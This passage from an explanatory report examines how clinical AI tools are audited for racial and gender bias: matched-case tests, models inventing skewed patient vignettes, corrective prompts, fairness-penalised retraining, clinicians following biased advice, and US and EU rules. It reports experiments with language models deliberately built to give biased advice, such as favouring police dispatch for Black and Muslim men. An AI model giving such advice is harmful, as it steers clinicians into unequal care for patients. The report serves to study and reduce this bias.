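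The evidence on wording is weaker. Alexander reports that stigmatising phrases caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful switches than neutral ones. But the phrases in UT Southwestern's examples also differ in medical content. One example compares "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The first phrase describes a patient in treatment, and the second a patient who is injecting heroin. A clinician would want to know which is true, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stigma. Huang and colleagues' notes about sickle cell disease had the same problem.

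Outcomes are an imperfect measure of risk because they depend partly on treatment. The patient who stayed well may have been in as much danger as the one who got worse, but received help sooner. If staff had treated one group more promptly, that group would look less at risk in the records. The models also had to choose between two patients, and a tool that rates patients one at a time might show smaller effects.

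### Asking the model to invent the patient

In another kind of test, the tester names a disease and asks the model to invent a patient who has it, whereas the tests above supply the patient. The tester repeats the request many times and compares the invented patients' race and gender with disease statistics. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with two models that reason before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

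They asked each model for cases of 18 conditions in American patients, using 10 wordings 100 times each, which gave 36,000 cases. For each condition, they subtracted a group's share of real patients from its share of invented ones. For example, if Black people made up 40% of real patients with HIV and 60% of invented ones, the difference would be +20 percentage points. They counted a difference of more than 20 points in either direction as a serious misrepresentation.

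| | GPT-4 (earlier study) | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median difference for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |
| Conditions with race misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with gender misrepresented | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models were no better than GPT-4 overall, and they exaggerated the share of Black patients more. Docking and colleagues didn't rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

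The models may be describing a typical patient each time instead of a realistic mix of patients. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will write only about women, even though each case is plausible on its own. The results fit this explanation, since both models exaggerated the share of whichever gender was already more common. In a sample of 20 DeepSeek-R1 reasoning texts, the model linked diseases to groups with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but gave no figures for these links.

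If a model that writes teaching cases nearly always gives a disease to patients from one group, students could learn that the disease hardly occurs outside that group. This fault also matters to auditors who use a model to write their vignettes. But it doesn't show that the model would misdiagnose anyone. A model might describe a Black patient whenever someone asks for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and still recognise the disease in a White patient whose note describes it clearly. To check, an auditor would need matched cases of sarcoidosis that differ only in the patient's race.

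### Which test detects which fault

| Fault | Test that can detect it | Test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives a less urgent level when the note says "woman" | Matched cases, analysed by direction | Calibration by gender, or a flip rate alone |
| The tool predicts spending instead of need | Calibration by race, checked against health | Matched cases, or calibration checked against cost |
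| A device overestimates oxygen in patients with dark skin | Comparison of its readings with blood tests, by skin tone | Matched cases that keep the same reading |
| An X-ray model misses more disease in one group | Error rates by group | Text swaps |
| A history of psychiatric emergencies moves a patient in danger down the queue | Matched cases with known outcomes | Matched cases that change only race or gender |
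| A model writes nearly every case of a disease about one group | Comparison of invented cases with disease statistics | Matched cases |

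## Repairs, clinical practice and legal duties

If an audit shows that a triage tool assigns Black patients lower urgency than matched White patients, the hospital can stop using the tool or try to repair it. Repairs include removing demographic identifiers from the note, instructing the model to ignore them, and retraining the model. A repaired tool can pass a repeat of the audit and still treat patients unequally.

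### Removing identifiers

Deleting the patient's race makes the Black and White versions of a case identical, so the tool will pass the audit unless it gives different answers to the same input. But the note may still contain details that indirectly indicate race (proxies), such as the patient's district or dialect.

Suppose that 80% of a city's Black patients live in the east and 80% of its White patients live in the west. A tool that does not use race as an input rates 50% of eastern patients as urgent, and 60% of western patients with the same symptoms. It therefore rates 52% of Black patients and 58% of White patients as urgent, even though swapping the race in a case would not change its rating.

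Removing more details weakens the proxies but also removes medical information. An address may matter to a discharge plan, and age and sex affect the probability of a heart attack. In *EQUITRIAGE*, hiding the name, age and gender almost eliminated one model's flips but greatly reduced two others' agreement with nurses. A hospital could hide only race and keep age and sex, though it would have to check that names and quoted speech don't reveal race.

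### A corrective prompt for epilepsy cases

The easiest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt, because a hospital can do this without access to the model itself. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (December 2025), Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz tested one such instruction on six of the leading models of the time. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one for the models to diagnose and one for them to decide whether to change the treatment. Each case had an affluent and a poor version. In the diagnosis case, the affluent patient was a male banker from Texas, and the poor patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes.

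In the corrective prompt, the researchers asked the model to consider the case "after all irrelevant facts are removed", without specifying which facts were irrelevant. Each model answered every version ten times with the prompt and ten times without it, for a total of 480 answers. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it listed epilepsy first, and a treatment answer as correct if it recommended adjusting the medication.

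Each cell below gives the share of correct answers without the prompt, then the share with it:

| Model | Diagnosis, affluent man | Diagnosis, poor woman | Treatment, affluent man | Treatment, poor woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 70% to 80% | 0% to 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% to 100% | 30% to 0% | 100% to 70% | 20% to 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% to 100% | 50% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 70% to 100% |
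| Grok 4.1 | 60% to 10% | 0% to 20% | 10% to 30% | 30% to 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% to 80% | 0% to 30% | 0% to 20% | 10% to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% to 20% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| All models | 58% to 68% | 13% to 42% | 63% to 67% | 38% to 58% |

On average across the models, the prompt narrowed the gap from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis and from 25 to 8 for treatment. Overall accuracy rose from 36% to 55% for diagnosis and from 51% to 63% for treatment.

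The averages combine models whose results moved in opposite directions. For diagnosis, the gap closed completely for Gemini and GPT-5.2 but widened for both Claude models and Kimi-K2. Grok's gap narrowed mainly because the model misdiagnosed the affluent man much more often, which a hospital would count as an improvement if it looked only at the gap.

The study can't show which detail caused the original gaps, because the paired patients differed in sex, origin, work and appearance all at once. Sex is also relevant to the diagnosis, because functional seizures, which look like epileptic ones but have a different cause, are more common in women. That could justify some difference in the models' estimates, but hardly a fall from 70% to 0%.

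The test also had no control prompt, so an unrelated instruction to reconsider the diagnosis might have helped just as much. The rates are imprecise too, because 7 correct answers out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. With only two cases, the results justify trying such a prompt on a particular tool but don't show whether it will work. The instruction to ignore demographics in *EQUITRIAGE* was just as unpredictable, helping one model and destabilising others.

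### Retraining on swapped cases

Retraining changes the model instead of its instructions. One method copies every training case, changes the identifier in the copy and keeps the same correct answer. The word "Black" then carries no information about the answer in the training data. Another method adds a penalty whenever the model answers two matched versions differently:

**Training loss = error on the correct answers + *λ* × (difference between matched answers)²**

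The developer chooses *λ*, which sets how much matching answers count compared with accurate ones. The penalty applies to justified and unjustified differences alike. In the earlier heart-attack example, the correct risks were 43% for the man and 25% for the matched woman. If the training also squares the errors and gives both patients equal weight, the model with the lowest loss has a gap of 18 / (1 + 2*λ*) percentage points between its two estimates. With *λ* at 1, it estimates 37% for the man and 31% for the woman. With *λ* at 4, it estimates 35% and 33%, and nearly passes the swap test because it underestimates the man's risk and overestimates the woman's by 8 points each.

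Training a model for the task may also help. In Aljohani and colleagues' 2026 audit of children's triage, the model trained for triage gave much more consistent answers across matched cases than the original, though it still treated children from richer and poorer neighbourhoods differently. Training on the task alone may explain the improvement, so this result doesn't show how much training on swapped cases would add.

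Training can also fit the model to the specific words in the test. A model trained on thousands of pairs of "Black man" and "White man" may still change its answers when a name or dialect signals race. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect bias persisted after training on human feedback.

A hospital should test a repaired tool on new cases, with demographic identifiers that the developer didn't use in training. Some of the cases should contain an identifier that ought to change the answer, to show whether the repair has removed useful knowledge. Checking the error rates for each group of real patients can reveal proxies for demographic identity that are missed when only the identifiers are swapped.

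Some faults need a different repair. The software that predicted spending instead of illness needed a new prediction target, because training on swapped race labels would still have left it predicting spending.

### What clinicians do with the advice

A clinician usually reviews a decision tool's advice before it affects the patient, and may reject it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied this step with 50 American physicians. Each physician watched a video of an actor playing a patient who described chest discomfort after a walk. The researchers randomly assigned 25 physicians to a White male actor and 25 to a Black female actor, and both actors read the same script.

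The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could change their answers. For the first two questions, everyone saw the same prepared GPT-4 response. For the other two, they could ask the model whatever they liked.

| | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before GPT-4's advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
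| Correct after GPT-4's advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| Improvement | 18 points | 18 points | about 0 |

Much of the improvement came from the first question, which only 12% of physicians initially got right. The correct answer was full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week.

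Goh and colleagues concluded that the advice improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. The physicians improved by the same amount in both groups, but with only 25 physicians in each, the trial could have missed a sizeable difference. The advice also did not close the existing gap, which favoured the Black woman, whereas an earlier study using the same films had found bias against her. The physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching. Each patient was played by only one actor, so the actors' manner could also have affected the answers.

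Above all, the trial didn't test biased advice. The prepared responses were the same whichever patient the physician saw, and the researchers had found no sign that GPT-4's suggestions for this case depended on race or gender. The trial showed that physicians will change their decisions after reading a model's advice. If that advice is worse for one group, following it could harm those patients.

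#### When the advice is biased

Two experiments have tested this danger directly. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical help or the police in response to calls about men in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices did not depend on the man's race or religion. The researchers then showed them advice from a language model deliberately trained to favour calling the police for Black and Muslim men. Both groups followed the advice and sent the police to those men more often.

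The wording of the advice made a large difference. When the same biased model flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, the participants' decisions stayed unbiased. A hospital may therefore be able to limit the harm from a biased tool by changing what staff see, even before repairing the model.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect on diagnosis in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge why patients were having severe trouble breathing. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some then saw predictions from models with a built-in bias, for example towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. To help expose the error, some predictions came with highlighting of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had supposedly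 relied on. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with highlighting, which was not significantly different from the fall without it.

These online experiments used planted biases much larger than most that audits have found, but they show that having a clinician make the final decision is not a dependable safeguard. However, clinicians don't adopt everything a model recommends. Goh and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did better alone.

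#### From a gap in advice to a gap in care

A simple formula shows how the two gaps are related. Suppose clinicians adopt the tool's recommendation in a share *k* of cases and otherwise keep their own decision, and that *k* is the same for every group and doesn't depend on the recommendation. Then:

**Gap in care = (1 − *k*) × gap in clinicians' own decisions + *k* × gap in the tool's advice**

If the clinicians would treat both groups alike, the tool's advice differs by 10 percentage points between the groups, and *k* is 40%, then the gap in care is 4 points. A matched-case audit measures only the 10-point gap in advice.

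A gap can also arise when the tool's advice is fair, and an audit of the tool alone would not find it. Suppose clinicians initially refer 60% of both the Black and the White patients who need a referral, and the tool correctly recommends a referral for all of them. If clinicians then change their decision for half of the remaining White patients but only a quarter of the remaining Black patients, they end up referring 80% of the White patients and 70% of the Black patients.

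### Bare models and installed tools

Most audits of language models send cases straight to a model. A hospital's tool adds instructions, a search step and data from the patient's record, and earlier tests of different configurations showed that any of these can change the result. ChatGPT Health is one of the few finished products that researchers have audited with matched cases, but patients use it without a clinician. Researchers know much less about how hospital tools affect different groups of patients once staff act on the advice.

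An AI tool can change while its product name stays the same. GPT-4 gave consistent answers to Goh and colleagues' chest-pain prompts up to August 2023. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. An audit done before the change would not have described the tool physicians used afterwards.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is piloting AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and its records give a rare view of human review in practice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. These decisions concern payment rather than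 diagnosis, and the totals don't show whether reviewers corrected the AI equally often for every group.

A hospital can collect better evidence by running matched cases through a test copy of its installed tool. During ordinary use, the hospital can also record how often staff override the tool's advice for each patient group and what they do instead. Override rates alone won't explain a difference between groups, because the groups may have different illnesses, but the hospital can use them to decide what to investigate.

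### The American ban on discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 US law, bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to patient care decision support tools, including software. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools also include paper flowcharts for triage.

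The rule's section on these tools, 45 CFR 92.210, also gives hospitals and other covered organisations "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools whose inputs measure any protected characteristic (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For each such tool, they must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. A language model that reads "55-year-old Black man" in a note appears to be such a tool.

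These duties took effect in May 2025 and still apply. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The ruling left the section on decision tools in place, and a Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Enforcement is less certain, and the American College of Radiology observed that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the government's intentions less clear.

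Neither duty requires a particular test. A matched-case audit would be useful evidence that a hospital had made a reasonable effort to find a risk, and a second audit could show that a repair had reduced it. If an audit found unequal treatment and the hospital did nothing, the finding could count against the hospital, since it would show that the hospital knew about the problem. Passing an audit would not prove compliance, because the ban covers discrimination that swapping demographic details in the text can't detect.

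The rule also leaves out some of the largest differences that audits have found. Homelessness, income and type of insurance are not protected characteristics, although a policy based on them may affect racial groups unequally. After the court's decision, the government can't use the cancelled provisions to act on differences affecting transgender patients. Software that predicts from past spending may not trigger the duty to identify tools, because spending doesn't directly measure race, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use.

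### Information about tools in health records

A separate American rule requires developers of certified health record software to disclose information about predictive tools, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The federal health department (HHS, 2023) said such software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals. The department wanted clinicians to be able to assess algorithms for fairness as well as safety and effectiveness.

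Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool have had to provide 31 items of information about that tool. Nonalgorithmic describes these items, which include the tool's training data, intended patients, validation and performance. Developers could have included a matched-case audit in this information, but they were not required to conduct one.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued the rule that removes the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools or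 keep that work up to date.

The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. Critics replied that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and monitor their safety. Both claims can be true, but the critics' point matters more for audits, because the same staff would read them. From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the purchase contract. The contract could also require matched-case results for the configuration the hospital will install, and new results after each update.

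### Medical device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some AI tools as medical devices. A 2016 law excludes software that supports a health professional's decision if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover tools meant for patients. According to Nonalgorithmic, many decision tools inside health records fall outside device review, so the ban on discrimination is the only federal minimum for them.

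The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the AI-enabled devices it reviews recommended that developers report performance separately for groups such as men and women, or patients of different races. A matched-case audit could support an application by showing how a tool responds to a stated identity, but it could not replace a group performance test, which measures how well the tool works in real patients from each group.

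### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, but most of the duties that matter for medical tools have not begun. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| System | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
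| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices are among the products with the later date, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. Listed systems on sale before December 2027 must comply only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A triage tool that a private hospital buys in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt from these duties for years. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law contains equivalent ones.

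When the duties begin, Article 10 will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A matched-case audit examines a tool's answers rather than its data, so it would not satisfy this duty by itself. It fits better in the technical documentation, which Annex IV of the Act requires to include test results and the measures developers used to check for discriminatory effects.

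The amendments also make it easier to test for bias using sensitive information, such as patients' race or health. Previously the Act allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. Orrick explains that the new provision covers AI models and systems more broadly but doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, sensitive information may be processed only when strictly necessary and when anonymised or synthetic data can't achieve the same purpose.

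Matched cases about invented patients are a form of synthetic data, so this condition may encourage developers to start with them. A developer who then wanted to use real patients' race would have to explain why invented cases were not enough. The developer could cite the software that predicted spending as a good example, because invented cases would not have exposed its bias.
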